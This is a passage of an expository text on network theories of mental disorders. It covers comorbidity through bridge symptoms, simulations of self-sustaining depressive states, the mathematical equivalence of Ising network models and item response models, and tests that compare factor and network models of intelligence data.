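The first principle excludes very little, since most researchers accept that mental disorders have many causes. Borsboom admits that the second is quite strict and may need revision. The third matters most, and he supports it with evidence from diagnosis, clinicians, patients and statistics. Diagnostic manuals sometimes require a causal link, as when compulsive cleaning must be a response to an obsession. Clinicians readily draw causal diagrams of disorders, and patients have little trouble saying which of their symptoms cause others. Many pairs of symptoms also remain associated when all other symptoms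 are held fixed.

Most of this shows that the links make sense to people. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* points out that critics need not accept intuition as a reliable guide to causes. Few would doubt that insomnia causes fatigue, so the objection is weaker there than for links such as the one between loss of interest and guilt. Intuition also can't show how strong a link is, and the fifth principle depends on strength.

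### Symptoms that link two disorders

About 45% of people who meet the criteria for one mental disorder also receive another diagnosis. Psychiatrists call this comorbidity. A common explanation is that the disorders share a root cause. Proposed shared causes of depression and generalized anxiety disorder include genes and a general tendency towards negative emotion (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2011, *The Small World of Psychopathology*).

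Network theory explains comorbidity through bridge symptoms, which belong to more than one disorder. For example, a person with post-traumatic stress disorder may develop insomnia, which leads to fatigue and poor concentration. Those are also symptoms of depression and generalized anxiety, and they can cause other symptoms of both disorders. On this account, comorbidity is expected because symptoms can cause each other even when a diagnostic manual lists them under different disorders.

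Cramer and colleagues studied depression and generalized anxiety using data from the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a large American survey. The diagnostic manual lists sleep problems, fatigue, restlessness and poor concentration under both disorders. The researchers drew a network of associations between symptoms, leaving out the weaker associations. Symptoms of the same disorder were no more strongly associated than symptoms of different disorders, and the researchers looked for separate clusters but found none. The strongest associations across the two disorders involved at least one shared symptom.

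When the researchers removed the shared symptoms from the network, few strong connections between the disorders remained. The main exceptions were depressed mood and loss of interest, which still had fairly strong links to symptoms such as anxiety. The researchers then looked at 1,059 people who had a shared symptom, such as poor concentration, under both disorders. In this group, the other symptoms were more frequent and more strongly associated.

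The first result is more informative. If two correlated disorders caused all the symptoms, even the unshared symptoms should be associated across disorders. The second is harder to interpret, because people selected for having symptoms of both disorders would be more unwell under any theory. Cramer and colleagues also found that a statistical model with bridge symptoms fitted better than one in which all symptoms were independent. But none of the models they compared contained a latent variable, so they did not test the bridge model against a common-cause model.

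Later studies have mostly found blurred boundaries too. Fried's *new network paper on comorbidity between mood and anxiety disorders* notes that the 2010 analysis used mostly healthy participants and describes a follow-up in a large psychiatric sample. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* (Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the follow-up again found strong connections between symptoms of depression and anxiety. The review also describes a study of 120 symptoms of 12 disorders in over 34,000 people, which found no sharp boundaries between any of the disorders.

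A single broad cause behind many disorders could also blur the boundaries between them. A study of depression and complicated grief, covered in the same review, matches the theory more specifically. It found that the symptoms formed two distinct clusters, connected through loneliness, emotional pain and emotional numbness.

Cramer and colleagues also suggested that people are more likely to progress from depression to anxiety than the other way round, because the symptoms specific to anxiety were more strongly linked to each other. They presented this as a hypothesis, since associations between symptoms cannot show which came first.

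### States that sustain themselves

Borsboom describes the development of a disorder in four phases. At first there are no symptoms. Then an event such as a bereavement activates some symptoms, which activate others. If the connections between symptoms are strong enough, the symptoms keep one another active even after the event has stopped having an effect.

A small model shows how this can happen. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from patients. Let $p$ be the share of a person's symptoms that are active, and let $s$ be outside stress. The network is at rest when

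$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(8p-4+s)}}$$

The 8 is the strength of the links, so active symptoms make further symptoms more likely. The 4 is a threshold that keeps symptoms inactive unless something counteracts it. A negative $s$ represents unusually favourable conditions, such as a lot of support.

Without stress, the equation has solutions at about 2%, 50% and 98%. The middle one is unstable. If 60% of symptoms are active at the start, the right-hand side is 69%. Putting 69% back into the equation gives 82%, then 93%, and the share rises until it reaches 98%. If 40% are active at the start, the share falls to 2%. The same person under the same conditions can therefore be almost free of symptoms or have nearly all of them, depending on what happened before.

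The table follows this network as stress rises and then falls, along with two networks whose links have a strength of only 3.

| Stress, in order | Strong links ($8p-4$) | Weak links ($3p-1.5$) | Weak links, same threshold ($3p-4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 99% | 91% | 6% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 6% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| −1 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| −1.1 | 1% | 9% | 1% |

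The strongly linked network jumps to the upper state when stress passes about 1.07. It stays there when stress returns to zero and recovers only when stress falls below about −1.07. The weakly linked networks have only one resting state at each level of stress, so they always return to where they began. With $3p-1.5$, the lower threshold puts that state at 50% when there is no stress. Keeping the threshold at 4 gives a more natural comparison, in which the weakly linked network has few symptoms throughout.

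The link strength needed for two stable states follows from the slope of the right-hand side. For a link strength $w$, the slope is $w\,p(1-p)$, which is at most $w/4$. If $w$ is 4 or less, the right-hand side never rises faster than $p$, so the two can be equal at only one value of $p$. With $w = 8$, the slope reaches 2 at $p = 50\%$, and the two can be equal at three values. The lower state disappears where the slope is 1, at $p \approx 15\%$, and putting this value into the equation gives the tipping point of 1.07.

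Borsboom distinguishes three kinds of treatment. The first acts on the symptoms, which in this example means pushing the active share below 50%. The second acts on the external field, although removing the original stress would not be enough here. The third weakens the links between symptoms, as when therapy teaches a patient to respond differently to a delusion so that it no longer leads to isolation. With no stress and a threshold of 4, the upper state disappears once the link strength falls from 8 to below about 6.7. Borsboom expects that successful treatment will usually need to change both links and symptoms.

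On this theory, mental health is the stable state of a weakly connected network. A grieving person may have all the symptoms of major depression and still be healthy in this sense, if the symptoms don't sustain one another and will fade with time. Someone with a strongly connected network may have no symptoms now but be vulnerable to the next stressful event.

Self-sustaining symptoms could plausibly explain why post-traumatic stress disorder outlasts the trauma. However, a lasting change in the brain could also keep the symptoms going, so persistence alone doesn't show that the symptoms interact. Borsboom thinks the network theory fits depression, phobias and other disorders with a fairly clear onset. He thinks bipolar disorder may require a network whose stable state is a cycle, and he is less sure that the theory fits conditions that develop slowly, such as autism and personality disorders.

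### A simulation of depression

Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016), in *Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System*, built a more detailed model from interviews with 8,973 twins in the United States. Interviewers asked whether the twins had had any of 14 symptoms of depression for at least five days in the past year. About 11% of the twins had met the criteria for major depression that year. The researchers used the answers to estimate a threshold for each symptom and a weight for each link. Their method was based on the Ising model, a probability model of on/off variables.

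They then used these estimates to simulate one person over time. At each step, symptom $i$ is active with probability

$$P(X_i^t=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b_i-A_i^t}}, \qquad A_i^t=c\sum_j W_{ij}X_j^{t-1}+S_i^t$$

Here $b_i$ is the symptom's threshold, $W_{ij}$ is the weight of its link with symptom $j$, and $X_j^{t-1}$ is 1 if symptom $j$ was active at the previous step and 0 otherwise. $S_i^t$ is stress. The number $c$ multiplies all the link weights, and the researchers set it to 0.8, 1.1 or 2.0 to represent weak, medium and strong connections. Each simulation ran for 10,000 steps.

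In the first set of simulations there was no stress, and every symptom was inactive at the start. The weakly linked network never had more than seven active symptoms in the plotted stretch, and it soon recovered without outside help. The network with medium-strength links developed more symptoms but also returned to a healthy state. The strongly linked network quickly became depressed and stayed that way. Cramer and colleagues compare this to depressions that seem to come out of the blue.

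In the second set of simulations, stress rose and fell repeatedly and acted equally on all 14 symptoms. The weak network responded smoothly. The medium and strong networks jumped between few symptoms and many, and almost never had around two to nine. The strong network entered the depressed state when stress rose to about 2 but left it only when stress fell to about −4. Successive states also became more alike shortly before a jump, which might serve as a warning sign. The simulations suggest that depression could be a matter of degree for people whose symptoms are weakly linked and a distinct condition for people whose symptoms are strongly linked.

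Part of the result on vulnerability follows from how the model works. Multiplying the links by a larger $c$ without changing the thresholds increases the total push towards activation, so more symptoms are likely at any level of stress. When the researchers analysed a simplified version with equal links, they found that greater connectivity widened the gap between the two states, as they had predicted, but also pushed the network towards depression in general.

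The data are a further limitation. The twins described one past year, so the weights reflect differences between people, while the simulation treats them as effects within one person from one moment to the next. Cramer and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that stronger connections found in groups of patients may not carry over to individuals. Also, none of the three settings used the estimated weights unchanged. The simulation shows that symptom links can in principle produce sudden onset, persistence and spontaneous recovery, but not that they do so in patients.

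The pattern of recovery may also be specific to depression. In *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system*, a similar simulation also produced more active symptoms when the links were stronger, but the symptoms never disappeared completely, even in weakly linked networks. In *The network approach to psychopathology*, Robinaugh, Hoekstra and colleagues (2019) reviewed 363 articles from the first decade of this research and concluded that the field should now concentrate on identifying robust findings and developing formal theories to explain them.

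### Symptoms and the brain

Many psychiatrists expect to find the causes of mental disorders in the brain. In 2015, former leaders of the US National Institute of Mental Health predicted that new diagnostic methods would redefine mental disorders as disorders of brain circuits. This expectation has an important precedent in general paralysis of the insane, a severe psychiatric condition that turned out to be caused by the syphilis bacterium. Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis (2019) argue in *Brain disorders?* that most mental disorders will not have an explanation of this kind if the network theory is broadly correct.

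Borsboom and colleagues first argue that a symptom network contains no common cause for researchers to identify with a brain abnormality. A reductionist could answer that science might explain the network piece by piece, matching each symptom to a brain state and each link to a neural mechanism. Borsboom and colleagues accept that this could work for some links, such as the one between insomnia and fatigue.

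They think it will fail for links that depend on what a mental state is about. A fear of germs leads to hand-washing rather than binge eating because washing is a sensible response to germs. Two people who both believe that the CIA is spying on them may search their homes for cameras, even if their brains store the belief differently. A purely neural description would leave out the belief they share.

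Some links depend on culture or surroundings. Guilt may be more likely to lead to suicide in one culture than in another. Gambling leads to debt partly because of how gambling machines work.

The first argument assumes that the network theory is correct, so it cannot count as evidence for the theory. Borsboom and colleagues acknowledge that their case is conditional, and that a brain circuit or chemical imbalance behind depression might still be found. They also cite the long and largely unsuccessful search for biological explanations. That lack of success is only weak evidence against a single cause, as it is in the search for a biological basis of *g*.

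The argument about content is stronger, but it only makes a brain test for a particular belief unlikely. A brain abnormality could still make some people prone to delusions, whatever their content. Borsboom's own theory allows for this, since the external field can include abnormal brain functioning. The argument about surroundings is also compatible with a disorder of the body. For example, lung cancer is a disease of the lungs even though smoking habits vary between cultures.

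*Comorbidity: Cognition and biology count!* (2010), a commentary on the original network paper, argues instead that disorders do exist, that symptom networks appear mainly at the level of behaviour, and that the core deficit commonly lies in cognition or the brain. The two sides disagree less about practice, because Borsboom and colleagues also want biological research, though on particular symptoms and the links between them rather than on the disorder as a whole.

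### Common causes and interaction together

In *Don't blame the model*, Bringmann and Eronen (2018) reject a contrast often used to argue for network models, that common-cause models suit medical diseases while models of interacting symptoms suit mental disorders. They argue that common-cause models are not inherently problematic, that no clear boundary separates them from network models, and that the contrast oversimplifies how medical diseases relate to mental disorders.

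Medical symptoms can affect one another even when they share a cause. A chest infection causes both coughing and fatigue, and the coughing may keep the patient awake and make the fatigue worse. Evidence that insomnia leads to fatigue therefore doesn't rule out a common cause for the symptoms of depression, though it does count against a model in which the common cause explains the whole correlation.

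Cramer and colleagues had addressed part of this objection in 2010. They distinguished the strict statistical model from the looser view of many clinicians, who believe in an underlying disorder but also accept that its symptoms affect one another. They also allowed for unmeasured causes that influence only some symptoms. The death of a loved one, for instance, seems to affect mood and thoughts of suicide more than other symptoms of depression. In their view, a network with several such causes still differs from a model in which one factor explains every correlation, but many models are possible between these two extremes.

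Network models of depression already contain a common cause. In the illustration above, as in the 2016 simulation, stress acts on all the symptoms at once. If people differ in how much stress they face, their symptoms will correlate partly for that reason, and the links between symptoms will add to the correlation. *Extending the network perspective on comorbidity* (2010) accordingly recommended adding latent causes to the network model. In such a hybrid model, some symptoms share a cause and also affect one another.

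The philosophical idea of a mechanistic property cluster leaves room for such hybrids, because a cluster could equally well be held together by a shared cause, by interactions or by both. As Borsboom and colleagues explain, Kendler and others proposed in 2011 that a mental disorder is a set of properties that tend to occur together because a variety of mechanisms connect them. The properties may be biological, psychological or social, and none of them is the essence of the disorder. Biologists and philosophers have described species in a similar way. Borsboom and colleagues present the network approach as a way to apply this idea, but Borsboom's five principles are narrower because they limit the components to symptoms.

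Bringmann and Eronen consider the contrast between static and dynamic models more fundamental than the one between common causes and networks. A network estimated from a single survey is static, even if the theory behind it is about change. A common cause can be dynamic, as when an infection worsens and then clears up.

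## Why network and latent-variable models can fit the same data

Many studies of symptoms and abilities measure each person only once, producing a table with one row per person. A common-cause model and a network model can often describe this table equally well because both imply the same probability for every possible row. The mutualism model with equal couplings was one example. A much more general result covers yes-or-no data, such as whether a symptom is present or an answer is right. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) proves it by rewriting the Ising model, a network model from physics, as a standard model from educational testing.

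### The Ising model

The physicist Wilhelm Lenz introduced the Ising model in 1920 to describe magnetism, and his student Ernst Ising studied it. In the model, each particle in a piece of iron points up or down and tends to point the same way as its neighbours. If this tendency is strong enough, nearly all the particles line up and the iron becomes a magnet.

In psychology, symptoms or test items take the place of the particles. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a symptom is present or an answer is right, and −1 otherwise. The probability of a whole pattern of answers is

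$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_i \tau_i x_i + \sum_{i<j}\omega_{ij}\,x_i x_j\right)$$

- $\tau_i$ is the threshold of item $i$. A positive value makes 1 more likely, and a negative value makes −1 more likely.
- $\omega_{ij}$ is the edge between items $i$ and $j$. A positive edge makes the two items more likely to match, and zero means that there is no edge.
- $Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all possible patterns, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

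Cramer and colleagues coded the variables as 0 and 1 in their simulation of depression. A different coding would change the thresholds and edges but not the set of probabilities that the model can produce.

If all the other items are fixed, the probability that item $i$ equals 1 is

$$P(x_i = 1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-2\left(\tau_i+\sum_{j}\omega_{ij}x_j\right)\right]}$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression of one item on the rest, so researchers can estimate the network by running one regression per item. This avoids computing $Z$, which is rarely practical because 30 items have more than a billion possible patterns.

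Epskamp and colleagues illustrate the model with three items. All three thresholds are −0.1, so each item leans slightly towards −1. Edges of 0.5 connect item 2 to items 1 and 3, and no edge connects items 1 and 3. For the pattern (−1, 1, −1), the thresholds contribute 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1 and the edges contribute −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The exponent is therefore −0.9, and exp(−0.9) is 0.4066. The exponentials for all eight patterns add up to $Z$ = 10.443, so this pattern has a probability of 0.4066/10.443, or 0.0389.

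| Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Exponent | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.3 | 3.6693 | 0.3514 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1.1052 | 0.1058 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.9 | 0.4066 | 0.0389 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.9048 | 0.0866 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1052 | 0.1058 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1.1 | 0.3329 | 0.0319 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9048 | 0.0866 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.0138 | 0.1928 |

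The two patterns in which all the items match are the most likely. Items 1 and 3 correlate at about 0.21, although no edge connects them, because both tend to match item 2. Among people with the same answer to item 2, the correlation disappears. If item 2 is −1, for instance, item 1 has a 77% chance of being −1 whatever the answer to item 3.

A researcher who had not measured item 2 would find an edge of about 0.22 between items 1 and 3. An edge can therefore come from a variable that the study left out.

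### The item response model

Item response models describe how answers to test questions depend on an ability, $\theta$, that nobody observes directly. With the same coding as above, the probability of a right answer is

$$P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-2(\alpha_i\theta-\delta_i)\right]}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the item's difficulty and $\alpha_i$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination. Versions with several abilities, or traits, replace $\alpha_i\theta$ with a sum such as $\alpha_{i1}\theta_1+\alpha_{i2}\theta_2$.

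The item response formula has the same form as the formula for a single item in an Ising network, but it uses ability where the network uses the states of the neighbouring items. Item response models also assume local independence, so for a given ability, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers.

### Replacing the edges with a latent variable

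Suppose that $n$ items all have the same positive edge, $\omega$, with one another, and let $s$ be the sum of a person's answers. Squaring $s$ produces every pair twice, along with $n$ terms $x_i^2$ that all equal 1:

$$s^2 = n + 2\sum_{i<j}x_i x_j$$

The part of the Ising formula that contains the edges is therefore $\exp(\omega s^2/2)$ times a constant, and the constant cancels because it also appears in $Z$.

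The next step uses a Gaussian integral, which the mathematician Mark Kac applied to magnetism in 1968:

$$e^{a^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{2a\theta-\theta^2}\,d\theta$$

This holds because $2a\theta-\theta^2$ equals $a^2-(\theta-a)^2$, and the area under the curve $e^{-(\theta-a)^2}$ is $\sqrt{\pi}$ for any $a$. Setting $a = s\sqrt{\omega/2}$ gives

$$P(x) \propto \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\theta^2}\prod_i e^{x_i(\tau_i+\alpha\theta)}\,d\theta, \qquad \alpha=\sqrt{2\omega}$$

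The integral replaces all the products $x_i x_j$, which represent the network's edges, with a single latent variable $\theta$. Each item now has its own factor containing only that item and $\theta$, so the items are independent given $\theta$. Each item follows a Rasch model with difficulty $-\tau_i$ and discrimination $\sqrt{2\omega}$.

This equivalence requires a particular distribution of $\theta$ across people. Among people whose answers add up to $s$, $\theta$ is normally distributed with a mean of $s\sqrt{\omega/2}$ and a variance of 1/2. Across everyone, $\theta$ follows a mixture of $n+1$ normal distributions, one for each possible total, weighted by the proportion of people with that total. Researchers who use item response models usually assume a single normal distribution instead.

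With weak edges, the mixture is so close to a single normal distribution that the difference hardly matters. If all thresholds are zero, the mixture has one peak when $\omega$ is below $1/n$ and two peaks when it is above. In *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018) simulated 25 data sets at each edge strength, with 10,000 people answering 20 items, and fitted a Rasch model with a normally distributed trait. The normal distribution fitted well for edges up to about 0.054, and a statistical test rejected it from about 0.066. (The paper's own figures are half as large because its formula counts each pair twice.) With stronger edges, a mixture of two normal distributions fitted much better.

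A poor fit to the normal distribution would not rule out a common cause. A common-cause model also predicts two peaks in the latent variable if people either have a disorder or do not. A good fit would not rule out a network either, since its edges might be weak.

A longer test normally measures an ability more precisely, but in this construction the variance of the latent variable $\theta$ among people with identical answers stays at 1/2 however many items there are. After an item is removed from a network with equal edges, the remaining items also no longer follow exactly the same kind of model. The equivalence therefore holds for one fixed set of items, and a longer or shorter test needs a new latent distribution.

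### Two traits from three items

When the edges differ, one squared total is not enough. The general method puts the edges in a matrix and splits it into its eigenvectors, which turns the sum over pairs into several squared, weighted totals. Applying the Gaussian integral to each square produces one trait for each nonzero eigenvalue. If $\ell_k$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue and $q_{ik}$ is the entry for item $i$ in its eigenvector, then the discrimination of item $i$ on trait $k$ is

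$$\alpha_{ik}=\sqrt{2\ell_k}\;q_{ik}$$

The square root only works if no eigenvalue is negative. In the three-item example, the edge matrix has zeros on its diagonal and eigenvalues of 0.707, 0 and −0.707. Epskamp and colleagues solve this by adding 0.707 to each place on the diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by the same amount. The eigenvalues are now 1.414, 0.707 and 0. The probabilities stay the same because the diagonal multiplies $x_i^2$, which is always 1. The change adds about 1.06 to the exponent of every pattern, and $Z$ grows by the same factor. With two nonzero eigenvalues, the network is equivalent to an item response model with two traits. Each item has a difficulty of 0.1 and these discriminations:

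| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Item 2 | 1.189 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 0.841 | −0.841 |

One can recover the edge between any two items by multiplying their discriminations on each trait, adding the products and halving the result. For items 1 and 2, this gives 0.841 × 1.189 / 2 = 0.5. For items 1 and 3, the first trait contributes about 0.35 and the second about −0.35, so the edge is exactly zero.

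The first trait looks like a general factor, since it raises every item. Its distribution has two slight peaks because all three items usually match. The second trait is a contrast between items 1 and 3, and its distribution is roughly normal. A researcher who found these two traits might try to name them, even though a network with two edges produced the data.

The number of traits and their apparent meaning depend partly on the numbers chosen for the diagonal. With 1 in each place, the eigenvalues are 1.707, 1 and 0.293, so three traits produce the same eight probabilities. With 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the matrix splits into one trait with discriminations of 1 for items 1 and 2 and another with discriminations of 1 for items 2 and 3. Each edge is now a trait, and the contrast has disappeared. No choice of diagonal reduces the number to one, because a single trait that affected all three items would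 also link items 1 and 3, which have no edge between them.

Marsman and colleagues show the same problem in a larger network, where two choices of diagonal give very different first eigenvectors. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from discriminations that the data do not determine. Researchers who simplify a network by keeping only the largest few eigenvalues should check how well the simplified model reproduces the associations in the data.

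*Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021) argues that equivalent models need not be equally plausible, because a restriction that makes sense in one may have no clear interpretation in the other. In the three-item network, the missing edge means that items 1 and 3 do not affect each other. In the first two-trait version, the edge is missing only if two independent influences cancel exactly. The version with one trait per edge avoids that coincidence, but it needs more traits as the network grows. A chain of 14 symptoms, each linked only to the next, has 13 edges and needs at least 13 traits, and a common-cause theory with that many causes explains very little.

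### Three explanations of one distribution

*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) adds a third explanation, selection, to the two discussed so far. In this explanation, the items are correlated because the data include only people in whom the items have produced some common effect, even though the items neither affect one another nor share a cause.

For example, suppose that three symptoms are unrelated and each occurs in half the population. A study includes everyone who has all three symptoms or none, but only 13.5% of everyone else. Within the study, any two symptoms correlate at about 0.61. The eight possible symptom patterns have the same probabilities as in an Ising network with zero thresholds and an edge of 0.5 between every pair of symptoms. Kruis and Maris prove the general result by multiplying each pattern's probability by its chance of selection,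 which contains the same squared total as the Ising formula.

Whether selection produces positive or negative correlations depends on how people are selected. Marsman and colleagues point out that if each symptom added the same amount to the chance of a diagnosis, selecting people with the diagnosis would produce negative correlations. In Kruis and Maris's version, the correlations are positive because people with nearly all the symptoms or almost none are more likely to be selected. Studies that recruit severely ill patients and healthy volunteers may select people in roughly this way, but selection is an unlikely explanation for correlations in a random sample of the population.

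Kruis and Maris use an invented example about a personality questionnaire to show how the explanations differ. Managers score higher on some questions than other people with the same overall trait score. In a common-cause model, those questions are biased. In a network model, the result suggests that the network lacks a relevant variable. If selection explains the correlations, the questions may measure the qualities that lead employers to make someone a manager.

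Kruis and Maris conclude that these are one model with three theoretical interpretations, and see the choice of interpretations as an advantage. Having three interpretations does help generate ideas, but the equivalence gives no reason to believe any of them, and a good fit to the data supports all three equally.

The same mathematics connects two kinds of neural network in machine learning. A Hopfield network is a memory made of on/off units that stores a pattern by strengthening the weights between units that match in that pattern. With $N$ units and stored patterns $\xi^1, \xi^2, \dots$, the weights are $w_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \xi_i^k\xi_j^k$. If the units change state at random according to these weights, the probabilities of their states form an Ising model, and each pattern contributes a squared total, $\left(\sum_i\xi_i^k x_i\right)^2$, to its exponent. A restricted Boltzmann machine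 has visible units, which represent data, and hidden units. It has no links within either group, so the visible units are independent once the hidden units are fixed, just as test items are once the traits are fixed. Applying the Gaussian integral to each square in the Hopfield network's exponent gives a restricted Boltzmann machine with one continuous hidden unit for each stored pattern and the same probabilities for the visible units.

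### Continuous scores

For continuous scores, such as results on ability tests, researchers usually estimate a Gaussian graphical model. Its edges are partial correlations between two variables with all the others held fixed. They come from the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Theta=\Sigma^{-1}$:

$$r_{ij\cdot\text{rest}} = \frac{-\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}}}$$

Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, work out what this network looks like if a single factor produced the data. With loadings $\lambda$ and a unique variance of 1 for every test, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

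$$\Sigma=\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}+I, \qquad \Theta = I-\frac{\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}}{1+\lambda^{\mathsf T}\lambda}$$

An off-diagonal entry of $\Theta$ is zero only if one of the two tests' loadings is zero, so a one-factor model with nonzero loadings implies an edge between every pair of tests. With loadings of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, test 1 correlates at about 0.32 with each of the others, and the edges are about 0.27. Tests 2 and 3 correlate at 0.20 and have an edge of 0.11. The edges remain because the other tests measure the factor imperfectly, so holding them fixed does not hold the factor fixed.

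Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger criticized network models, arguing that partial correlations remove the variance that all the variables share and leave mostly error. Waldorp and Marsman replied that if this were true, data from a one-factor model would produce a network without edges. Such data actually produce a network with every possible edge. No information is lost, because the original covariances can be recovered from the full matrix of partial covariances.

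The critics' worry about unreliable edges has some basis in practice. If all tests correlate at $r$, the edge between any two of $n$ tests, which is their partial correlation, is $r/(1+(n-2)r)$. For correlations of 0.49, this gives 0.17 with six tests, 0.06 with 16 and 0.01 with 100. In a sample of 500 people, random error in a partial correlation among 16 tests has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a study could easily miss many edges of 0.06. The network would then look sparse, with no edge between many pairs of tests, even if a single factor produced the data.

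The method of estimation can make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart. The LASSO, a popular technique, sets weak edges to exactly zero on the assumption that the true network is sparse. Epskamp and colleagues compared it with methods that shrink edges without removing them. They used two simulated data sets, each with 500 people and ten yes-or-no items, one generated from two correlated factors and the other from a sparse network. A method that kept all the edges predicted the factor data most accurately, while a method close to the LASSO did best on the network data. The estimated edge matrix also had two dominant eigenvalues for the factor data and none for the network data. Researchers can therefore learn about the underlying structure by comparing how well the methods predict, but not from the zeros that the LASSO itself creates.

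### What correlations can test

A sparse network and a one-factor model make different predictions, so enough data could distinguish them. Van Bork et al. (2018) prove that, under a one-factor model, the partial correlation between two measures always lies between zero and their ordinary correlation, whichever of the other measures one holds fixed. Their test rejects the model if a partial correlation is stronger than the ordinary one or has the opposite sign.

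Mutualism can break this rule even when all its couplings are positive. Suppose that abilities 1 and 2 each help ability 3 with a coupling of 0.5, that there are no other couplings, and that all three ceilings are independent and have equal variance. Abilities 1 and 2 are then uncorrelated, but their partial correlation holding ability 3 fixed is −0.2. Among people who are equally good at 3, those who got less help from 1 tend to have had more from 2. An estimated network would therefore have a negative edge between abilities 1 and 2 even though neither affects the other, so an estimated edge is not the same as a coupling.

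The test cannot detect every network. If all the edges are positive, holding other variables fixed can weaken a correlation but never strengthen or reverse it, so the network satisfies the rule even if most of its possible edges are missing. To detect such a network, researchers need to check whether some partial correlations are exactly zero, which is difficult when the one-factor model predicts very small ones. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* proposes comparing how well each model predicts the whole data set, based on three differences in how the models relate ordinary and partial correlations.

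Even this comparison cannot distinguish a one-factor model from a dense network with the same pattern of edges. Six tests have 15 possible edges, but under one factor, six loadings and six unique variances determine all of them. A network theorist could treat those 15 edges as real interactions and match the factor model exactly, but would still have to explain why the interactions follow such a regular pattern. Mathematicians call a matrix with this pattern "low-rank", and for the Ising model this means a few traits can reproduce all the edges.

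Clusters in a network are also consistent with both models. *Exploratory graph analysis* presents a method for finding the number of dimensions in a data set, which relies on the fact that several latent variables should produce several strongly connected clusters in a network. We would therefore expect depression symptoms to form a cluster whether the symptoms affected one another or depression caused them all.

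A variable from outside the test, such as a person's occupation, can help tell the models apart. If a factor causes all the scores and is their only connection with occupation, differences in average scores between occupations must be proportional to the loadings. For example, if one test has twice the loading of another, it should show twice the gap between any two occupations. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* presents a way to test this with only two measures, provided that the outside variable has at least three categories. If the gaps are not proportional, the factor cannot be the only connection. The scores might affect one another, or occupation might be directly related to a particular skill.

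### The limits of equivalence

Equivalent network and latent-variable models give the same probabilities for answers observed at one time, but they can predict different results if someone changes one of the variables. In the three-item network, item 1 equals 1 for 42% of people. If an experimenter could force item 2 to equal 1 for everyone, that share would rise to 69%. In the equivalent two-trait model, it would stay at 42%, because changing an answer does not change the traits behind it.

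Marsman and colleagues distinguish between a statistical model, which describes the data, and a theory about what produced them. They add that data collected after an intervention will again fit both an Ising model and an item response model. An experiment can distinguish two particular theories, but it cannot show that one class of statistical models is correct. It also cannot distinguish the theories if the common-cause theory also lets the measures influence the latent variable. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* (Romeijn and Williamson, 2018) applies a similar idea to a single latent-variable model, using interventions to determine values that observation alone cannot.

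The equivalence also does not cover change over time. The eight probabilities in the three-item example could describe a population in which everyone's answers stay the same for life, or one in which each person moves through all eight patterns within a month.

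## Evidence from measurements taken once

A factor model and a network model can predict different correlations, so researchers can fit both to the same scores and see which fits better. Several groups have done this with intelligence tests, and the networks have usually fitted better. But the groups mostly chose the networks' edges after looking at the data, which gives a network an advantage.

### Networks and factor models of intelligence tests

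These studies measure fit in several ways. The statistic χ² measures the gap between the correlations that a model implies and the observed ones, and it grows with the number of people. The RMSEA adjusts this gap for sample size and for the model's complexity. By a common rule, values below 0.05 are good and values below 0.08 are acceptable. Two other measures, the AIC and the BIC, add a charge for every number that the model estimates from the data:

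$$\text{AIC} = \chi^2 + 2k, \qquad \text{BIC} = \chi^2 + k\ln n$$

Here $k$ is how many numbers the model estimates and $n$ is the number of people. Lower values are better.

*Extending psychometric network analysis* (Kan, van der Maas and Levine, 2019) began with data from 1,800 Americans aged 16 to 89 who had taken all 15 subtests of the WAIS-IV, a widely used intelligence test for adults. In one factor model, *g* explained the correlations among four narrower factors: verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. In another, the four factors correlated freely. To build the network, a search procedure started with all 105 possible edges and dropped those that probably did not differ from zero, which left 49.

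The *g* model had a χ² of 923, compared with 130 for the network. The network had more estimated parameters (64 against 34), but its BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, was still much better (610 against 1,177, where lower is better). Letting the four factors correlate freely hardly helped, with a BIC of 1,167.

Choosing edges from the data can make a network look better than it is. If a researcher adds one unnecessary edge, picked in advance, χ² falls by about 1 on average, which is less than the AIC's penalty of 2. If the researcher instead tries 50 unnecessary edges and keeps the best one, χ² typically falls by about 6, so the AIC improves even though the edge is spurious. The BIC is less prone to this error because its penalty is about 7.5 per edge in a sample of 1,800.

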